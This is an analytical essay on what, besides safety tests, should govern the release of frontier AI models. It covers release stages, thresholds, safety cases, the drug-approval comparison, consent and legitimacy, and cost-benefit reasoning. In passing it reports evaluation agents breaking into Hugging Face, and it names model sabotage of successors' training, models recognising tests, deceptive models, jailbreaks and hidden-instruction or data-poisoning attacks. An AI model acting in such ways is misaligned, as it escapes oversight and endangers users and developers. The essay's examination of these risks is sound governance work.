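# Criteria beyond safety and efficacy for deciding whether to release an AI system

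## What a release decision is and what evaluations measure

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) build such models, and each company decides for itself when to release one, meaning make it available outside the company. They base this decision largely on tests meant to show whether the model could help someone do catastrophic harm, whether the safeguards against such use hold, and how well the model does the work customers want.

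Many people think that, besides safety and efficacy, a release decision should also depend on how the gains and harms compare, who receives them, whether the people exposed to the risk agreed to it, whether they could accept the reasons for it, and who gave the company authority to choose for them. Judging these proposals requires some knowledge of what the decision involves and what a developer can learn from its tests.

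### The degrees of release

A developer chooses whether to release a model, to whom, in what form and with which safeguards, and later whether to restrict or withdraw it. These choices depend on one another. For example, a model that the developer would not sell to the general public may be acceptable to release to a few vetted security researchers.

At one end of the range, the developer keeps the model in-house. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, in which staff train and test it in sandboxes (computing environments without internet access); internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Internal use carries risks even though the model has not yet been released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*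 (2026) treats heavy use of AI inside AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage by a model, because a model there could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety.

Access for selected outsiders, such as testers, partner companies and trusted customers, comes next. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from the filters that apply to everyone else. General access is wider still, and is offered through an app or through an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to the model. The model stays on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch how people use it, tighten the safeguards, or switch it off.

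At the far end, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, run it privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer can stop distributing the weights but cannot recall the copies. Evidence that justifies one degree of release may therefore be far from enough to justify the next. For example, evidence that a filter works perfectly on the company's own servers does not support publishing the weights, because people can run their copies without the filter.

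### From tests to sign-off

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers. All twelve described safeguards for release and some form of internal or external oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a planned release, and seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. The policies use different terms for much the same sequence of steps.

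A developer begins with a threat model, an account of how its system could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic likewise limits its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns through its usage rules and its research on societal impacts. Safety tests designed around these risks would not detect other harms, such as a release slowly putting many people out of work.

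An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, so developers use indirect tests. METR notes that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Testers use good prompts and useful tools to try to get the model's best performance, since an attacker would do the same. Even so, OpenAI treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world, because people will later find better ways to use it.

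The stand-ins also give one-sided evidence. OpenAI says some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but a high score does not establish that it has. The company therefore adds attacks by human experts and third-party testing, then makes what it calls a holistic judgment. Developers also test efficacy, meaning how well a system does what it is offered to do, mostly with benchmarks in coding, mathematics and similar work. Neither OpenAI's governance framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a pass mark for efficacy.

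The developer compares the safety results with a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which it must add safeguards or withhold release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold could expand existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards in place during development. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

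In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, meeting the threshold required stronger safeguards but did not bar release.

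Other thresholds are harder to test for. Anthropic has one for the automation of AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the threshold then in force, but it had to rely partly on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

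An outside reviewer can look at the same material and come out somewhere else. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that quotes the company's filing to investors, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the strength of what it expected from future models. The day before, it had reported that its newest released model probably did not meet it. The two statements are compatible, since a threshold of this sort concerns the direction of a whole research programme, which no test of a single model will settle. (How far thresholds also embody value judgments is a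 separate matter.)

Once a model is at or near a threshold, developers focus on safeguards. To prevent misuse, they train classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers, and add monitoring, user vetting and protection of the weights against theft. To guard against misbehaviour by the model itself, they rely on containment, monitoring and training. They test these safeguards with red teams, which attack the system and look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the filters, and with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding them. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an account of changes made since then, OpenAI says it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its own training environment. Passing such tests is limited evidence that safeguards will hold, because attackers adapt.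 For that reason, Anthropic expects its protections against weapons misuse to hold but does not guarantee it.

Residual risk is the danger that remains after safeguards are in place. If OpenAI judges it too high, its framework prohibits deployment until further measures reduce it. If OpenAI judges it acceptable, the company must record why and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions matter for withdrawal because they give the company a reason, recorded in advance, to reconsider the release.

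Developers increasingly put all this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI has recently introduced safety cases. Anthropic used to prescribe lists of controls for each level of capability, found the lists too rigid for future models, and now asks what a developer would have to argue. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. It then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. This format lets critics say which claim fails.

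Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than for each release. A new model comes with a system card, which contains its test results, and a model significantly more capable than its predecessors gets a separate risk analysis. The periodic reports must also explain whether, and why, the company believes the benefits justify the risks. So one leading developer already considers more than safety in the narrow sense, though its policy does not specify how to compare benefits with risks.

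Someone then has to approve the release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but in the company's November account, the advisory group still has a reviewing role and the board committee still has an oversight role. According to the same account, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its own standards.

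At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on the risk report and any resulting release plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. Google DeepMind's framework names no single officer. Its February 2025 version assigned approval of the company's response to a threshold being reached to internal governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council.

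At all three companies, the people who approve a release are part of the company's own structure. Outsiders test and comment but have no vote under these procedures.

### Drug approval as the model

The phrase "safety and efficacy" comes from the regulation of medicines. In the United States, companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe since 1938, and that it works since 1962. The phrase has since spread beyond drug regulation, for instance to a 2015 statement on editing the human germline, which also called for broad societal consensus.

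The company applies for approval of a particular drug, at a particular dose, for a particular condition. It submits results from laboratory and animal studies and, usually, three phases of trials in people. The first phase uses a small group to find a tolerable dose, the second uses a larger group of patients to look for an effect, and the third enrolls hundreds or thousands of patients, who are typically assigned at random to the new drug or to a comparison. The law requires "substantial evidence" of efficacy from well-controlled studies. The FDA judges safety by weighing side effects against benefits for the patients in question, so it will accept toxicity in a cancer drug that it would reject in a headache pill.

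When the FDA decides whether to approve a drug, it does not consider the price, who will be able to afford it, or whether the public at large wants the drug to exist. The company generally need not show that the drug beats existing treatments. The FDA can leave these questions out partly because other institutions provide further checks. Ethics boards review the trials, and volunteers must give informed consent. Doctors decide whether to prescribe the drug, and patients can refuse it. Insurers and health services negotiate over price, and courts hear claims from people who were injured. Safety and efficacy are the test for only one step in this process, which weakens any argument that they should be enough for AI because they were enough for medicines.

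A more basic difficulty with the comparison is that a drug application names a use, while a general-purpose model has no single use. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that risk management for safety ordinarily starts from a system's intended use, likely users and operating conditions. For frontier models, the analysis must also cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. They write that methods for anticipating misuse are immature because what such a model can do depends on the prompt, its tools and the other systems it works with, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

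Without a stated use, there is no obvious efficacy trial to run, because a trial has to specify what the product should do, for whom, and compared with which alternative. The contrast between drugs and general models is not absolute, since doctors also prescribe drugs for conditions outside the approved label. But a trained person decides whether the patient gets the drug, and the molecule stays the same. A regulator can still test a product built on a general model for one purpose, such as reading X-rays, but that test doesn't settle whether to release the underlying model.

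Releasing an AI system also differs from approving a drug in who bears the harm and who grades the tests. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the patient who takes it, who also gets its benefits, but a hospital whose computers go down in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. AI developers both run and grade their tests, with outside help of their choosing, whereas drug companies run trials but don't grade them. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed narrowing this second difference with a framework for legislation in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the framework would give regulators the power to block commercial releases whose risks they found unacceptable.

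### Further conditions, and the right to decide

Proposals for going beyond safety and efficacy add conditions of four kinds.

- Distribution: the gains and losses from a release should fall fairly on different people, as well as adding up to a net gain.
- Consent: people whom a release exposes to serious risk should have agreed to bear it, either personally or through someone entitled to agree for them.
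- Public justification and authorisation: the developer should have reasons that everyone subject to the decision could accept despite their different values, and on some views it also needs permission from a public body.
- Accountability: the developer should have to explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

These conditions bear on two questions, what makes a release right and who is entitled to decide on it. The second is a question of legitimacy, the right to make a decision for others, which is separate from whether the decision is correct. Distribution bears mainly on the first question and authorisation on the second. Consent bears on both, since a person's agreement can change what it is permissible to do to them and who gets to choose.

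Whether a release turns out well is a separate question from whether the decider had the right to make it. The FDA had the authority to approve the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999, but the approval turned out badly, and the drug's maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed a raised risk of heart attack and stroke. A company that sold an unapproved drug which later proved excellent would have helped its customers, but it would still have made a decision it had no right to make. Similarly, a developer might test a model thoroughly, judge its benefits correctly and release it to everyone's advantage, and people could still ask what gave it the right to take that risk on their behalf. OpenAI has conceded something similar on the narrower matter of AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*,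 the company wrote that whether to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", but it has not made the release of its models conditional on any such choice.

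## The view that safety tests and existing law are enough

Some people would say that OpenAI had nothing to concede. In their view, a developer may release a model once it has tested for serious dangers, put adequate safeguards in place and made sure it is not breaking the law. It does not also have to show that society will benefit, that everyone will get a fair share of the gains, or that the public approves.

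Many who argue this way belong to an American tradition of light regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended what he calls "permissionless innovation". According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks that people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only after they were "proven safe", like drugs. Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) that "excessive caution isn't safe" and can kill. They want the government to support voluntary testing and respond quickly to concrete threats.

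These writers mainly discuss what the government should require, and they ask for less than the view described here because they would leave testing voluntary. A legal right to release a model also doesn't show that releasing it is right. A newspaper may legally print many things that a decent editor would leave out. A conclusion about what developers ought to do requires the further premise that a company has done all that others can reasonably ask if it passes its safety tests and obeys the law.

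### Rules a developer can check in advance

Before it trains a model, a company can set a threshold for a specific danger, such as how much the model helps someone make a pathogen. Its staff can then run a test that the model could fail and that outsiders can repeat. "Societal benefit" is much harder to define. Chilson and Thierer point out that a general-purpose model has countless safe and valuable uses and some dangerous ones, and nobody could list them all before release, let alone add them up. A standard this vague would let companies approve, and hostile officials block, any model they liked.

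A recent case supports the worry about officials. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a commercial version of its Mythos model with heavy safeguards. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked in the White House's science office, describes what followed in *Leviathan Waking* (2026). Administration officials learned of a jailbreak that got round some of the safeguards and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. When it did not, the government imposed export controls covering everyone who was not a "U.S. person". Anthropic could not check who its users were, so it shut the model off for all of them. Less than two weeks earlier, the president had signed an order that set up voluntary testing and stated that it created no licensing requirement. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026), Chilson and Thierer objected that a few officials had forced a company to take down a product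 used by millions without publicly explaining why. Ball notes that the FDA, by contrast, has to give detailed written reasons for rejecting a drug, and the company can appeal, ultimately to the courts.

The episode is good evidence for publishing standards in advance, but weaker evidence that they should cover only safety. Safety is also less clear-cut than the argument requires. Anthropic had trouble defining its threshold for automated AI research, and METR and Anthropic interpreted much the same evidence differently. Chilson and Thierer themselves ask what "proven safe" means and who would define it. A defender of safety-only standards can answer that safety is still clearer than societal benefit, because a company grading itself might fail a pathogen test but will rarely find that its own product does society no good. That is a sound reason to distrust "societal benefit" as a standard,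 but not to reject every condition beyond safety, since anyone can check whether a company published its reasons or obtained a permit.

### Freedom to trade, and harm to others

The case for leaving developers and customers alone owes much to John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's conduct against their will only to prevent harm to others. On this view, disliking a model is not a good enough reason to stop a company from selling access to it to a willing customer.

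Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about AI's larger risks, makes a version of this argument in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* He imagines a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim, where residents vote on everything that anyone builds. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque and would probably lose the vote. Most people would think the town shouldn't get to vote on it. Masley thinks the same of a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and a quarter don't care about. Chilson and Thierer add the constitutional argument that AI models produce speech, so requiring companies to get approval before release looks like prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. This argument limits only what the government may do, so a company would still have to decide for itself what to consider before a release.

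The argument covers only trades that do not harm others, and releasing a frontier model may harm people who never use it, even if the model cannot help make weapons. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider a model that hundreds of millions of people and organisations rely on. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads, or plant material in the training data that makes the model malfunction later. Systems across the economy could then fail, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe on its own. A model could therefore pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still put outsiders at risk.

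Defenders reply that the law already deals with harm to outsiders. American developers have a common-law duty to take reasonable care, and fraud is a crime whether or not it involves AI. They can also say that nearly everything people do affects someone else, so a rule against any effect on outsiders would leave almost no freedom. Masley suspects that some complaints about the side effects of data centres are really attempts to control people who use a product the complainers dislike.

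These replies work well for ordinary harms. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and it requires a cause the victim can trace and a defendant who can pay. After a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid, there might be neither. Masley makes an exception for such risks, comparing them to whether your neighbours may own nuclear weapons, which he thinks the public should control. So although the freedom to trade is a strong reason to ignore mere disapproval of a model, it only weakly supports letting a company decide alone how much catastrophic risk to impose on other people.

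### Buying as a kind of vote

In November 2026, Anderson Cooper of CBS told Amodei that nobody had voted for the changes AI was bringing, and asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. "No one," Amodei answered, and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions. Dmitri Bolt disagreed in the conservative outlet Townhall, arguing that AI executives are accountable to the free market, which he calls "a different form of democracy", and to a government that regulates the effects of their products. In his view, people pay for models they find useful, and a company whose models nobody wants will fail. Bolt also thinks that voters are bad at foreseeing how a technology will be useful, and that a society that voted on every advance would probably stop making them.

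Masley cites polls in which about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily and half of web developers say they use AI daily. This fairly answers the claim that there is no demand for AI. Purchases also reveal things that opinion polls can miss, because people give up money or time to make them.

However, purchases don't record the views of people who don't buy, and declining to subscribe doesn't protect them from what other people do with the model. Larger customers also have more influence, and an employer who buys a model for its staff makes the choice for them. Even a satisfied customer's purchase is weak evidence of whether the model should exist. Masley reports that Americans tend to say AI helps with most of the things they use it for, but also that it is more likely to make society worse. Both can be true, for instance if someone uses a chatbot to keep up with colleagues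 but would prefer that none of them had one. Garrison Lovely, a journalist critical of the AI companies, claims in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that people would reject the attempt to build machines that replace them if they ever got to vote on it, but sales figures can't show whether he is right.

Bolt can reply that outsiders can influence the decision through the government. He accepts that legitimacy differs from competence, and that democracy should decide who holds power and how far it extends. But then the market shows a developer whether customers want its product, while lawmakers decide what it may do to everyone else.

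### Leaving social policy to legislatures

Defenders are happy to hand it over. A developer's staff know a lot about how models behave, but they have no special knowledge of how many lost jobs a country should accept in exchange for cheaper services, and no mandate to decide. Legislators have the mandate, and they have tools that a release board lacks, such as taxes to redistribute the gains. (The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has also objected to adding wider public participation to decisions about AI.)

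In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball develops this division of labour from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's work. Some questions are democratic, including how much catastrophic risk the public will tolerate and how it wants to trade safety against usefulness and competition, while others are technical, such as how serious a particular jailbreak is. Ball thinks politics handles questions of fairness tolerably well but technical questions badly, so he would leave the technical ones to competing private bodies under public supervision.

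This division is sensible, but it creates a problem for the view that safety tests and existing law are enough. If the public should decide how much catastrophic risk to tolerate, then a company that sets its own thresholds is making a decision that belongs to the public. Ball himself does not think existing law is enough, and he wants Congress to pass a law that limits both the industry and the government.

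Congress has been slow to legislate on AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July on the most capable models, was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other. Democrats won both chambers in November, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. The states have had mixed success. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House declared itself "categorically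 opposed". Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, also objects to a federal proposal that would stop states from making certain AI rules for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI".

There are two good replies to the objection that legislatures are too slow. The first is that they have been acting on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a trade group had asked him to veto it. Considering a rule and declining to pass it can also be a decision. The second reply is that a legislature's delay doesn't give a company the right to make social policy in its place, so people who want new rules should press lawmakers to write them.

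Both replies are fairly convincing about authority, but they don't show that it is acceptable to release a model before the law catches up. A company that holds a model back until then is not governing anyone, although its customers do have to wait.

### What delay costs

Chilson and Thierer argue that waiting can be deadly, and they point to the history of drug approval as proof. An official who approves a harmful drug gets the blame, but hardly anyone notices the people who die waiting for a good one, whom they call an "invisible graveyard". Their main example is beta-blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart conditions. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

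In *FDA Drug Review Reforms* (2020), Chorniy, Blair and Bailey report that the FDA takes 466 days on average to approve a new drug, and that a three-month delay is associated with one fewer drug in development for the same type of disease. If the delay causes the drop, some patients go without a treatment because nobody develops it. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes research estimating that a half-year delay in approving Covid vaccines cost about a trillion dollars in the United States alone, even though the process was faster than usual.

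These figures measure what people lose by waiting, which has to be set against what they gain when a regulator catches a bad drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) tried to weigh the two in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* By convention, a trial must have no more than a 2.5 percent chance of leading a regulator to approve a drug that doesn't work. Lowering that limit makes the regulator more likely to reject a drug that does work, unless the trial gets bigger. Using data on the burden of different diseases in the United States, the two economists calculated which limit would do the least harm overall for each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy, the best limit was 27.9 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5 percent. The right amount of caution therefore depends on what people stand to lose by waiting,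 and the FDA was far too cautious about pancreatic cancer and not cautious enough about prostate cancer.

Chilson and Thierer argue that people could lose more from a delayed frontier model than from a delayed medicine, since a general-purpose model can speed up work across the whole economy. They also note that models often last only 10 to 15 months, so even a short delay uses up much of a model's useful life. But they don't estimate the losses from any delayed model, and the comparison with drugs partly weakens their argument. A patient with no other treatment loses the drug's whole benefit while waiting, whereas someone waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one and loses only the improvement.

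Chilson and Thierer also object that compulsory approval favours big companies, which can afford lawyers and delays that would ruin a start-up. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has similarly accused Dario Amodei of Anthropic of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Although the burden on start-ups is a reason to oppose certain laws, it does not justify OpenAI or Google setting lower standards for themselves.

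The argument from delay also fits badly with the claim that "societal benefit" is too vague to use. Chilson and Thierer want safety assessments to count the benefits that people would lose by waiting, such as faster diagnosis and higher productivity. A developer that can estimate those benefits well enough to count them in favour of release can also tell when they are small. A defender could reply that nobody needs to estimate each model's benefits, because new technologies have usually done enough good to justify a general presumption in favour of release. That reply is consistent, but past technologies are a poor guide to a model whose worst effects might be far worse than theirs.

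### Whether the law should govern models, uses or companies

If developers may release any AI system that is safe and legal, a lot depends on what the law regulates. Most proposals would regulate either AI models or their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that for frontier AI, the law should mainly regulate the companies that build it.

A law about models applies to any model with a certain property, such as the amount of computation used to train it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and later versions added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Under a law like this, each new model has to be checked against the threshold, and release is a natural time for the company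 to publish its tests and precautions. But training computation is a poor measure of danger. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which got better results by "thinking" for longer before it answered, and a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was probably below the threshold. It is also hard to say what counts as a new model when companies constantly adjust and combine old ones. A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, but that would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. The FRONTIER Act still uses the 10^26 threshold.

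A law about uses puts most of the duties on the bank, hospital or employer that uses the model, so a developer could release a general model with few obligations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could be the most burdensome of the three because it covers so many people, though it may seem the natural choice for someone who wants to leave innovators alone. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to things like jobs and loans. Its wording was so broad that a business advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, since the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A law about uses would also miss some of the worst risks. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, its users will probably not be able to tell.

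Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover any company that spends more than some large sum on AI research, for example $1 billion a year. The company might have to report regularly on dangerous abilities it finds in any of its models, released or not. It might also have to report any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether or not it calls the decision a release. Release would then be one of several risky decisions, alongside training a model, using it internally and guarding the company's secrets. They do not say how strict the rules should be, which could range from disclosure alone to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power stations.

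A company might try to escape such a law by splitting itself up, but courts and regulators can already treat related firms as one. A harder problem is that smaller companies might one day build dangerous models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, though they think the biggest developers would still need rules of their own.

Their reason for focusing on companies also limits what a safety test can show. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, whereas a bank's mistake can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking and write that "There is no such thing as a safe model per se". A model that passed its tests in March could be dangerous in June if the company stopped watching for misuse. Someone who thinks safety tests are enough can accept this and require the company to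 keep testing and monitoring after release. That makes the view more demanding, but it still doesn't require anyone's consent or a fair distribution of the gains.

This view depends most on the claim that passing a company's safety tests means a model is safe enough to release. If the results leave open how much risk is acceptable, someone still has to decide that, and a company that says it merely applied the test has made the decision without admitting it. Philosophers who study inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting a claim on incomplete evidence, argue that even deciding how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

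## The view that the benefits must outweigh the harms and be fairly shared

How much evidence a developer needs also depends on what people would lose if it held the model back. A small risk of a serious accident might be worth taking for a model that could help cure a common cancer, but not for one that writes slightly better advertisements. A test for dangerous capabilities can't distinguish these cases, because the two models could get the same score. Many economists and philosophers therefore think the developer should compare the likely benefits of a release with the likely harms. Some of them add that it matters who benefits and who is harmed.

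### Comparing a release with the alternatives

According to the net-benefit rule, a developer should release a model only if the expected benefits minus the expected harms are greater than for the best alternative. "Expected" means that each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion counts as a loss of $100 million.

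The alternatives to releasing a model to everyone now include releasing it later, to fewer people, with stronger safeguards, or not at all. Suppose that releasing a model to everyone today would bring $10 billion in benefits and $4 billion in expected harm, a net gain of $6 billion. If the developer gave it to security researchers first and to everyone else three months later, the benefits would be $9 billion and the expected harm $1 billion, a net gain of $8 billion. The developer should therefore give it to researchers first, even though releasing it to everyone today would do more good than harm.

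Governments already compare benefits with harms. American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1981, and radiation law has its own net-benefit test.

The rule can be stricter than a safety threshold, because it would block the release of a fairly safe model that was almost useless. It can also be looser, since a model that helps attackers break into computers might pass if it helped defenders much more.

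The trouble is that somebody has to supply the numbers. A developer can forecast its sales, but it can only guess at the probability of a rare disaster. If the one-in-ten-thousand chance above was really one in a hundred, the expected loss is $10 billion instead of $100 million, and a company that wants to release its model has a motive to believe the lower figure. (It also has to decide whether to count harms that a rival's model would cause anyway, which is a dispute of its own.)

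### The case for releasing early

Some people who weigh the benefits against the harms favour moving quickly, even when the risks are enormous. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to make people worry about AI, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today should accept a lot of risk to get superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, reasonably soon. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

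His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. Without a launch, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33 percent if a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives.

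A developer can also wait while researchers make the AI safer, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait. In his model, about 2.5 percent of people die each year, so waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when that year's research lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points. The wait would be justified if it cut the risk from 20 percent to 15, but not if it cut it from 4 percent to 3. Over most of the range he considers, the best delay is less than ten years. Very slow safety research is a reason to launch sooner, because people gain little by waiting for it, unless the initial risk is so extreme that it is better never to launch.

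He then makes the model more realistic. Researchers will probably learn fastest once they have the finished system, so the best plan is often to build it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. If they can also test the system, they should launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. The tests in his model usually can't distinguish a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from a 20 percent chance, but they can identify clearly terrible systems. They help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

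The main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. If AI killed everyone, it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Suppose humanity could otherwise last for a million years. A 50-year delay would lose one part in 20,000 of that future, while lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save one part in 100. On these figures the delay is well worth it, provided nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. Bostrom made much the same point in 2003, and in the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that he has left out factors that an all-things-considered choice of timeline would need to include.

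Bostrom's calculation leaves out people's wish for humanity to survive after their own deaths, and most people's concern for grandchildren who haven't been born. A defender can reply that governments give very little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and that it would be odd to start with AI, but one can want humanity to survive one's own death without caring about the distant future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even bigger ones. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the push for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he is older than most people and so has more to gain than they do from an early launch.

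Few releases offer a benefit as large as 1,400 years of life, but Bostrom's reasoning about delay still applies to them. A developer should keep working on a model's safety as long as another month of work would prevent more expected harm than the delay would cause. For most models, that could justify a longer wait than it would for a cure for ageing, because people can keep using the old model in the meantime.

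### What a total can hide

Releasing an AI system can benefit society overall while causing large losses for some people. Suppose a release affects two groups of a million people each. People in one group earn $100,000 a year and gain $1,000 each, while people in the other earn $25,000 and lose $600 each. The gains exceed the losses by $400 million, but the harms could still outweigh the benefits if losses to poorer people count for more.

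| Invented example | Change per person | Total change | Weight per dollar | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million people earning $100,000 | +$1,000 | +$1.0 billion | 0.5 | +$0.5 billion |
| One million people earning $25,000 | −$600 | −$0.6 billion | 2 | −$1.2 billion |
| Both groups | | +$0.4 billion | | −$0.7 billion |

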